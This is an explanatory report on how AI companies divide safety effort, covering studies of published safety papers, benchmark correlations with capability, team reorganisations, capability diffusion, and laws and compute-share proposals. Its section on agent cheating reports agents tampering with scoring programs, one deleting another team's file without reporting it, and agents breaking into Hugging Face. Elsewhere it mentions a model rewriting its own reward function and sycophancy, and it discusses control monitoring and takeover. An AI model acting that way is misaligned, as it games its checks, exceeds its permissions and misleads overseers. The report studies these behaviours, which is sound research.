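Newcomers to safety research tend to pick topics close to what they already do. AI companies have a commercial reason to do the same, because product safety, which addresses harms from systems now on sale, protects their revenue. For example, a company might have 100 safety staff, half working on product safety and half on severe risks from future systems. If it hires another 100 people for product safety, its safety staff doubles, but the number working on severe risks stays the same.

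Product safety includes stopping a legal chatbot from inventing court cases, while work on severe future risks includes designing safeguards that would still work if a model were trying to sabotage its developers. Few customers ask for such safeguards. Much safety work serves both purposes. For example, a filter that blocks questions about making bioweapons protects a company's reputation today and might prevent a catastrophe later.

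### What three companies published up to mid-2024

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The study, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers only technical research that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. Each paper went into the one category that fitted it best. Nine categories had papers, and two that interested researchers elsewhere had none:

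| Research area | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 |
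| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they actually believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe for theoretical reasons | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build misbehaving models in order to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 |
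| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 |

The top four areas account for 86% of the papers. Delaney and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to how each kind of research affects a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Training on human ratings (RLHF) helps with all three. Research on model organisms could hurt a company, because a demonstration that models can deceive people might alarm the public and encourage regulation. Such a demonstration might also make a court more likely to find the company negligent if one of its products later deceived somebody.

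Even within human feedback research, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer RLHF to longer-term approaches such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well, because it made up nearly a quarter of the papers even though it benefits products only indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may be the reason. They left values out of their analysis of incentives, even though the wish to reduce large-scale risks helped motivate the founding of all three companies.

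The counts also miss unpublished work. Companies may keep robustness research secret because it could help attackers. The search also missed some relevant Google DeepMind research on how AI agents cooperate.

Enough time has passed to check some of the study's predictions. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more work on control if outsiders showed that it was promising. By August 2026, Anthropic was running a system that checked its agents' actions before the agents carried them out, so the zero in the table doesn't reflect current practice. They expected little growth in work on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Papers on model organisms and control were still rare at the main machine-learning conferences in 2026, though companies publish much of their safety work elsewhere.

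### A study that found a different gap

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) came close to the opposite complaint in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, finding that companies concentrated increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release. They collected 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five AI companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from the universities.

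Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for terms linked to high-stakes uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They counted only 67 company papers, splitting credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Eight were about misinformation and six about behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. None of the behavioural papers from companies or universities covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

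The 67 papers are 4% of the companies' research on generative AI, but that share overstates the neglect of these topics because only about a sixth of the research concerns safety. Based on the study's own figures for how many papers in each area are about safety, these topics make up roughly 12% of the companies' safety papers. A keyword search will also miss papers on false answers that don't use a term such as "hallucination".

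The two studies seem to disagree because they divide research differently. Delaney and colleagues look for neglected ways to prevent large-scale harm, while Strauss and colleagues ask whether researchers study a model before or after its release. Here are examples of how the two distinctions combine:

| | Before release | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Current harms | Training a chatbot not to insult people | Studying whether lonely users become dependent on it |
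| Severe future risks | Testing whether a model would resist shutdown | Watching a company's own AI agents for sabotage |

Strauss and colleagues count an RLHF paper as pre-release alignment research, even if its main effect is a more pleasant chatbot. They reused some data from the earlier study by Delaney and colleagues, so a single paper can support both studies' conclusions. The categories are blurry. Strauss and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic paper as research on sycophancy, a familiar product problem, while Delaney and colleagues cite it as evidence of power-seeking because a model in the experiment tried to rewrite its own reward function.

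Both studies suggest that companies avoid research that could produce evidence against them. Research with model organisms might show that a company's training methods can fail, and research on its chat logs might show that its product harms users. Companies have good legal reasons not to publish either finding.

Neither study establishes that company research has shifted toward product safety. Delaney and colleagues treated 31 months as a single period, so they could not show a change within it. Strauss and colleagues tracked changes over time and found that attention to bias, a harm from current products, declined. Their alignment category grew quickly, but it covers both making models helpful and preventing them from seeking power, so the growth could have come from either.

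### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some work that companies call safety may be hard to tell apart from making models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. This single "capabilities score" captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

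They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. In every row here, a higher benchmark score means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 89% |
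| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −88% |

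For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. A company can raise its scores on these benchmarks just by training a bigger model. If it then advertises the higher scores as safety progress, safety will seem to grow automatically with investment, even though the company has put no additional resources into safety.

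Google DeepMind reported results on one set of questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a measure of safety, even though the benchmark's creators had warned against this. Scores on those questions have a 77% correlation with capability, and the creators included the questions only for comparison with the real test.

A count of safety resources should therefore give little weight to work whose only measured benefit would have come from a more capable model anyway. Anthropic's 6% estimate mostly avoids counting such work because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability. Counts of papers are more likely to include it. Ren and colleagues note that people often assume research is about safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.

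Excluding product safety wouldn't solve this. Bias and jailbreaks are problems for today's products, but scores on their benchmarks in the table don't rise much with capability. Research aimed at the distant future can end up measuring ordinary reading comprehension. For example, scores on QuALITY do rise with capability, and researchers use it to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI whose work people can't fully check.

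The correlations don't show that the underlying research is useless. A researcher who tries two training methods on the same model can learn which makes it more truthful, even if bigger models usually score higher. Ren and colleagues doubt that people will keep making such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. The models they studied date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed.

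### Reorganisations at OpenAI

Changes to a company's teams might reveal priorities that its publications don't. Five months after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, it closed AGI Readiness, another team with a long-term purpose. The team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world could handle increasingly powerful AI, according to Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* (2024). Its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving because he thought his research would have more impact outside the company, wanted to be less biased, and felt he had done what he came to do. Quartz reports that the team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist and the other members joined other teams.

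This closure alone is weak evidence of how much work on severe risks OpenAI was doing. More worryingly, Fortune (2024) reported that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, and that employees had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before launch. Parmy Olson's later estimate suggests that OpenAI has since rebuilt its safety staff, though nobody outside the company knows how many of them work on severe risks.

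In early 2026, OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation and said the staff would continue to do similar work. The closure was less serious than the team's name suggests. Data Phoenix quotes OpenAI describing the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. One news story, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, appears to have confused it with the researchers who work on making models follow human intentions.

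Two changes in the summer of 2026 matter more because they affected people who assess dangerous models. In July, as its head of safety systems left, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. The merger could give safety researchers earlier access to new models and more influence over training, but it also means that the person who hears their objections is responsible for research progress.

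The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes the company as saying that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. The two sides largely agree that different people are responsible for different risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. That could matter for dangers that span several subjects, such as an AI that uses hacking skills to escape and then improve itself. But it isn't evidence of a cut in safety staff, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

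### Whether product safety prepares companies for later risks

People who aren't worried about companies focusing on product safety can reply that this work trains staff and produces methods that will be useful against more serious dangers. For example, researchers first became interested in unlearning partly because European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, and a company can't easily remove one person's data from a trained model. Others then adapted it to remove dangerous knowledge. Delaney and colleagues describe a method that reduced a model's score on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions almost to the level of random guessing, with little loss of general ability.

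But methods built for products can also create problems. Strauss and colleagues cite research showing that people sometimes prefer convincing flattery to the truth, and RLHF then rewards the flattery. In Ren and colleagues' tests, more capable models were more sycophantic. A developer who relies on RLHF to supervise a superhuman system might train it to tell people what they want to hear.

The strength of this reply depends on how much product-safety work also helps against severe risks. The company in the earlier example doubled its safety staff from 100 to 200 by hiring only for product safety. If a fifth of product-safety work is also useful against severe risks, the company's effective effort on those risks rises by only a third, from the equivalent of 60 people to 80.

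Some research, such as safety by design, may gain almost nothing from product work. Safety by design includes attempts to build AI with mathematical proofs that its risk is below some limit. Companies have little reason to abandon their current methods for it. The UK government has put £59 million into that approach.

For other severe risks, the commercial incentive may arrive late. Companies had little reason to study control when their models only answered questions. Once AI agents were writing a company's code and running its experiments, sabotage would have damaged the business, so monitoring the agents became worth paying for. Commercial pressure could produce more of this work as agents take on more important jobs, but it would do much less for research that has to start years before the danger affects a company's own operations.

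## Whether safety effort reaches all the developers of powerful AI

A company that monitors its own agents for sabotage does not protect against sabotage by other developers' agents. If a few companies do most of the safety work while many others learn to build powerful models, the industry's total safety spending can grow quickly and still leave most of the danger unaddressed.

Suppose that a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year is

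annual risk = danger ÷ (1 + safety spending ÷ $10 million)

where "danger" is the risk that its models would pose with no safety work at all. Developer A leads the industry. Developer B is a year behind and spends little on safety. All the numbers are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's danger | 10% | 20% |
| A's safety spending | $90 million | $390 million |
| A's risk | 1% | 0.5% |
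| B's danger | 0% | 10% |
| B's safety spending | $10 million | $30 million |
| B's risk | 0% | 2.5% |
| Average safety spending | $50 million | $210 million |
| Total risk | 1% | about 3% |

Both developers spend more on safety in the second year, and average safety spending more than quadruples. A's models become more dangerous, but A's risk halves because its safety spending rises faster than the danger. Total risk still triples, because B can now build what A built a year earlier. B accounts for 7% of the safety spending and five sixths of the risk. Moving $100 million from A's safety budget to B's would cut total risk to about 1.4% at no extra cost, but a company is unlikely to fund a competitor's safety work.

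### How old capabilities get cheap

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why developers like B catch up. Money buys computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h gives the number of operations an investment buys, and f_a gives the performance a developer can get from them. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

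These improvements have two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect lets a given budget buy a better model, so the biggest spenders also move ahead. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $2.2 million three years later, and a developer that still spent $100 million would get what $4.5 billion would have bought at the start. Language models may improve at a different rate, but the same logic applies.

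The leaders have also raised their spending faster than everyone else and kept their best algorithms secret, so their lead can grow. But any particular capability can still spread. If a leader finds a model is uncontrollable and decides not to release it, falling costs will eventually let a less careful developer build a similar one. A leader that slows down to work on safety also gives others time to catch up.

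Developers can skip the training cost by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Around the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months and said it had narrowed over the previous two years. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* described open models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality".

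A gap that short limits what one careful company can achieve. Anthropic switched on its full protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025. If the same gap holds for biological knowledge, a comparable model could become available to download sometime between September 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic's classifiers could not block the questions people ask it.

### How many powerful models there will be

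Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass certain levels of training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. They assumed that the compute used for AI grows about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40% of it goes to training models for release, and that developers divide it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. These are their median forecasts:

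| | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 operations | 23 | 77 | 165 |
| Models above 10^26 operations | 0 | 24 | 81 |
| Models above 10^27 operations | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| New models that year with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute | 31 | 15 | 15 |

The forecasts for the end of 2028 are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations (a threshold used in EU law) and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 to within its 90% intervals, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning had fitted it to data that included those years. The totals are probably too low because the underlying database lists only notable models. They also count models rather than developers, and one company may release several.

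Whether these numbers are alarming depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the number of dangerous models could grow sevenfold in four years. It could grow even faster, because better algorithms will make a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2028 more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2024. If a model is dangerous only when it is more capable than the systems defending against it, the last row matters more, and it stays at about 15 models a year. Safety work at a handful of companies could plausibly cover most of those 15 models but is much less likely to cover all 165.

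### How often different developers' models cheat

Nobody publishes safety spending for all these developers, but outsiders can test how their models behave. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

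Gray Swan tested 20 models. These rates come from its tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
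| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also had the best grades in the AI Safety Index. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest rates, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had higher ones.

When cheating rates differ this much, a model that handles a small share of tasks can account for most of the cheating. If people gave 90% of their tasks to GPT-6.2 Astra and 10% to Gemini 3.8 Flash, agents would cheat on about 7% of all tasks, and nine tenths of those cases would come from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

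The three Google DeepMind models show why it is hard to judge safety by company. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in the same month as Neon, cheated more than twice as often as Neon. All three came from a company with the same safety staff, so a company's total safety effort is a poor guide to how much of it reached a particular model.

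Cheating rates are only loosely connected to spending. A company might get a low rate because it worked hard to prevent cheating, or because it happened to choose training tasks that were hard to cheat on. More capable models might also cheat less without any extra safety work, though the AI Security Institute's tests give some evidence against this. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no relationship between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that researchers blamed training and alignment techniques instead. But the rates in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* range only from 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, so a relationship could still appear across a wider group of developers.

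Those rates come from cybersecurity tests of older models, so they don't contradict Gray Swan's lower figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. They suggest that a model's rate depends heavily on the task. A low rate doesn't rule out a serious incident. OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face, according to InternetUA. The most careful developers often have the most capable models, and a rare failure by one of those models could do more harm than frequent cheating by a weaker one.

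### Cheap models in the hands of attackers

The spread of capability has most clearly begun to cause harm in cybersecurity. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers took software that security professionals had designed to test their own defences and combined it with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models. Artex, the most prominent of these tools, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

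The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The AI tools are faster and more thorough than people, and they cost little to run. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. Cheap AI is doing real harm here, but the harm falls far short of a catastrophe that only better AI safety research could have stopped. Attackers also use resold access, so they don't depend entirely on open models, and persuading every open developer to be careful wouldn't solve the problem.

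Even if good practice stops nearly all of the attacks, open models shift the work of prevention from a few AI developers to a very large number of organisations. A company can block a dangerous request once, on its own servers, but after a comparable open model appears, every hospital, school and small business has to find its forgotten passwords and unprotected systems before an attacker does. Counts of AI safety staff or spending include none of this work.

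Defenders have AI too, and Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that it was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project that maintains Linux, the widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core software in one month. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, another NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker doesn't mind if an agent breaks something in somebody else's network. Pilz and colleagues had anticipated part of this difficulty when they wrote that automated defences may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without a person checking.

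### How careful developers can protect everyone else

The two-developer example ignores the fact that B can learn from A. A safety method may cost $100 million to develop and $1 million to copy, so ten developers could all use it for $109 million, instead of the $1 billion they would spend if each invented it. In the example, if published methods gave B the benefit of about two fifths of A's safety spending, total risk in the second year would fall back to 1%. If B gained more than that, the industry would be safer than when it started, even though B spent only $30 million.

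Safety methods can spread from one developer to others, as has already happened with RLHF and, to some extent, with classifiers against weapons requests. Safety research may spread better than capability research because companies have less reason to keep it secret. But publishing a method isn't enough, since the developers of the models that did worst in Gray Swan's test can read the same papers as everyone else. Someone has to adapt the method to each model, and a developer in a hurry may skip that work.

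A developer can watch for misuse and cut off customers only while a model runs on servers the developer controls, so these protections are lost when people download the model and run it themselves. Much of what the leading companies spend on monitoring therefore protects only the people affected by their own services. Training a model to behave well or removing dangerous knowledge before release carries over to each downloaded copy, though the new owner can retrain it.

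Leading developers also get dangerous capabilities first, which gives society time to prepare. A company whose new model can find security flaws could use it to fix common software before weaker models can find them. How well this works depends on the danger. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Defence also mostly benefits the public, so they suggest that governments may have to pay leading developers to do it. Open models are four to eight months behind, so a government that takes a year to sign a contract would be too late.

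The concentration of compute is another reason for optimism. If severe risks come mainly from the models with the most compute, and two or three careful companies end up with most of it, safety work at those companies would cover most of the danger. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20%. Both are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from the equivalent of 384,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, while the world's total roughly tripled. The two companies' growth would be good news if they remain more careful than their rivals.

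Kumar and Manning assumed the opposite trend, in which more developers train models at the largest scale. If the largest training run uses half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can do a run that size, compared with up to twenty if it uses 5%. Concentrating more compute in the largest runs would therefore reduce the number of models near the frontier.

It would do less to reduce dangers that need only a fixed amount of compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches about 80% within five years, but everyone else's compute still grows nearly fiftyfold, enough to reproduce today's most capable models many times over.

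## Laws that make safety spending rise with the size of a model or company

A law can require safety spending from developers who would never choose to spend much on it. Passing one takes deliberate effort, but afterwards it can raise safety spending automatically as AI grows. Most current laws require a company to start testing and reporting once its models' training compute or its revenue passes a threshold. Whether spending keeps rising beyond that threshold depends on what the law requires. A report costs about the same to write at a large company as at a huge one, but a rule that a quarter of all compute must go to safety would make safety spending rise in proportion to compute.

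### Four laws and their triggers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. The Act also requires tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. Under its chapter on *General-purpose AI models*, a developer can show compliance by following a code of practice, and otherwise must satisfy the Commission that its own methods are adequate. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

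California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The full duties fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model. Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within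 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits, which no other state law requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

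| Law | Trigger | Start | Required spending after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | Could rise with the danger of the model |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the full duties | January 2026 | Mostly fixed, with some cost per model |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue | January 2027 | Mostly fixed |
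| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Mostly fixed, though auditing a bigger company probably costs more |

California law places the same duties on a developer whether its model was trained with 10^27 operations or slightly over 10^26. The EU's duty to reduce risks is more open-ended. If a new model is much better at hacking than the last one, its developer may need much stronger safeguards to satisfy the European Commission. So the EU law could make safety spending rise with capability if the Commission enforces it strictly.

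### What a duty costs a small company and a large one

Suppose complying with one of these laws costs a company $20 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. Here is how that compares with the fines, and with a rule giving safety a quarter of all compute, for companies that spend half their revenue on compute:

| | Revenue of $1 billion | Revenue of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance cost | $20 million (2% of revenue) | $20 million (0.02%) |
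| Largest Californian fine for one violation | $1 million (0.1%) | $1 million (0.001%) |
| Largest EU fine | $30 million (3%) | $3 billion (3%) |
| A quarter of compute for safety | $125 million (12.5%) | $12.5 billion (12.5%) |

The compliance cost has an elasticity of zero with respect to revenue, though in practice it would rise a little because bigger companies release more models. If a company pays $10 million for its framework and staff plus $2 million to assess each model, one that releases two models a year pays $14 million and one that releases ten pays $30 million. If the second company has a hundred times the revenue of the first, the elasticity is about 0.17.

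Fines raise safety spending only if the extra spending makes a fine less likely. If each company had a 10% chance of the maximum fine and could halve that chance by doing more safety work, the work would be worth up to $1.5 million to the smaller company and $150 million to the larger one under the EU law. In California it would be worth $50,000 to either, much less than one researcher's salary. Bad publicity and lawsuits add to the incentive, but California's fine does very little on its own to make a rich company spend more than a poorer one.

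### Complying on paper

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. It doesn't set a safety standard. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, but it writes that framework itself and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So a company could drop a promise to pause, as several did in their voluntary policies, without breaking the law.

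The duty to follow the framework still makes it harder for a company to quietly break its public promises. But it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. Independent audits would catch broken promises, but companies could still make weak ones.

### How thresholds go out of date

Compute thresholds are easy to apply because a company knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use. But they go out of date as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in September 2025, when California enacted SB 53, could be matched three years later with about 6 × 10^24. The newer model would fall below even the EU's threshold, though it could be just as dangerous.

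A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 81 models will have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. The threshold has to rise to keep covering only the leading models, but it has to fall to keep covering a fixed level of danger.

California's heavier duties apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year, so a well-funded startup could train a very capable model while subject only to the lighter duties. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California may then need another law.

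From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The EU has more flexibility. *CHAPTER V*, an annotated copy of the rules by the law firm Hannes Snellman, explains that the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its number of users, its autonomy or the tools it can use. The Commission also defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", so the standard rises as those models improve, even if the numerical threshold stays the same.

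### Paying for the regulator

A law that requires government testing needs a regulator with enough staff to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that one proposed testing requirement would constrain developers only as far as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US institute that would do the testing, has the capacity to carry it out. It adds that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch.

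IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times what its predecessor could get in 2024. Charging AI companies a fee to fund the regulator would tie its budget to the industry, as user fees do in some older industries. The $84 million is 0.08% of the $105 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had in August 2026. A fee set at that percentage of revenue would double the regulator's income if revenue doubled.

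California considered fees in SB 1047, an earlier bill that its governor vetoed in 2024. A draft of the bill on LegiPlex would have created a Frontier Model Division that could charge fees and pay them into its own fund. But the division could have spent the money only after the legislature approved it, so its budget would not have grown automatically with the industry.

### A required share of compute

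The most direct way to make safety spending rise with a company's size is to require a minimum share for safety. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring companies to give, for example, 25% of their compute to safety research and 70% to customers, which would leave 5% for everything else, including capability research. The proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, which wants to slow or "pace" AI development. For a company spending $40 billion a year on compute, as Anthropic now does, the safety minimum would be $10 billion, at least four times what Anthropic's safety compute costs today. The minimum would rise in proportion to the company's total compute, an elasticity of 1.

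A company would be tempted to relabel capability research as safety. To address this, Lifland and colleagues propose that auditors check that the company publishes all the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. The auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety, because a company that did capability research with that compute would be giving the results to its competitors. But publication wouldn't stop a company from filling its quota with easy, pointless experiments, and some research on biological weapons or hacking would have to stay secret.

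Gan found that committing to a constant share for safety before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, except when safety work also advances capability. That exception covers plenty of real safety work, such as RLHF.

Dean and Larsen instead propose a maximum share for capability research, such as 15% of compute. Companies would log every job on their chips, recording who ran it, for how long and with what code and data. AI systems and people would sort the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the totals, which the company might publish every two weeks. Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects not counted as capability research, so readers could judge whether the company had sorted them fairly.

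Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by putting these disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks. That would make a materially false disclosure illegal in California, but the fines are small, which is one reason they want stronger liability later. They estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error from hidden or misclassified compute to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a company reporting that it is at the 15% cap could be using 21% for capability research.

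A cap on capability research doesn't guarantee any safety research, because a company could use all the freed compute to serve customers. Its main benefit would be extra time. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, so they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

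Under IFP's proposal, the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to safety research, to protecting society, or to spreading existing AI more widely. Safety spending might then rise with danger, but a company could also respond only by serving more customers.

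A limit on the risk each company may cause would tie safety effort most closely to need. Lifland and colleagues give the example of limiting each company to a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company with a more dangerous model would have to make it safer or stop. They consider this the best system in principle, but nobody can yet measure this risk reliably, and a malicious or incompetent government could abuse the judgements involved.

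### Amodei's five principles

Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory testing of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). At the end of November, Amodei outlined a broader law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
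- Government agencies or licensed testers would test frontier models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
- Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

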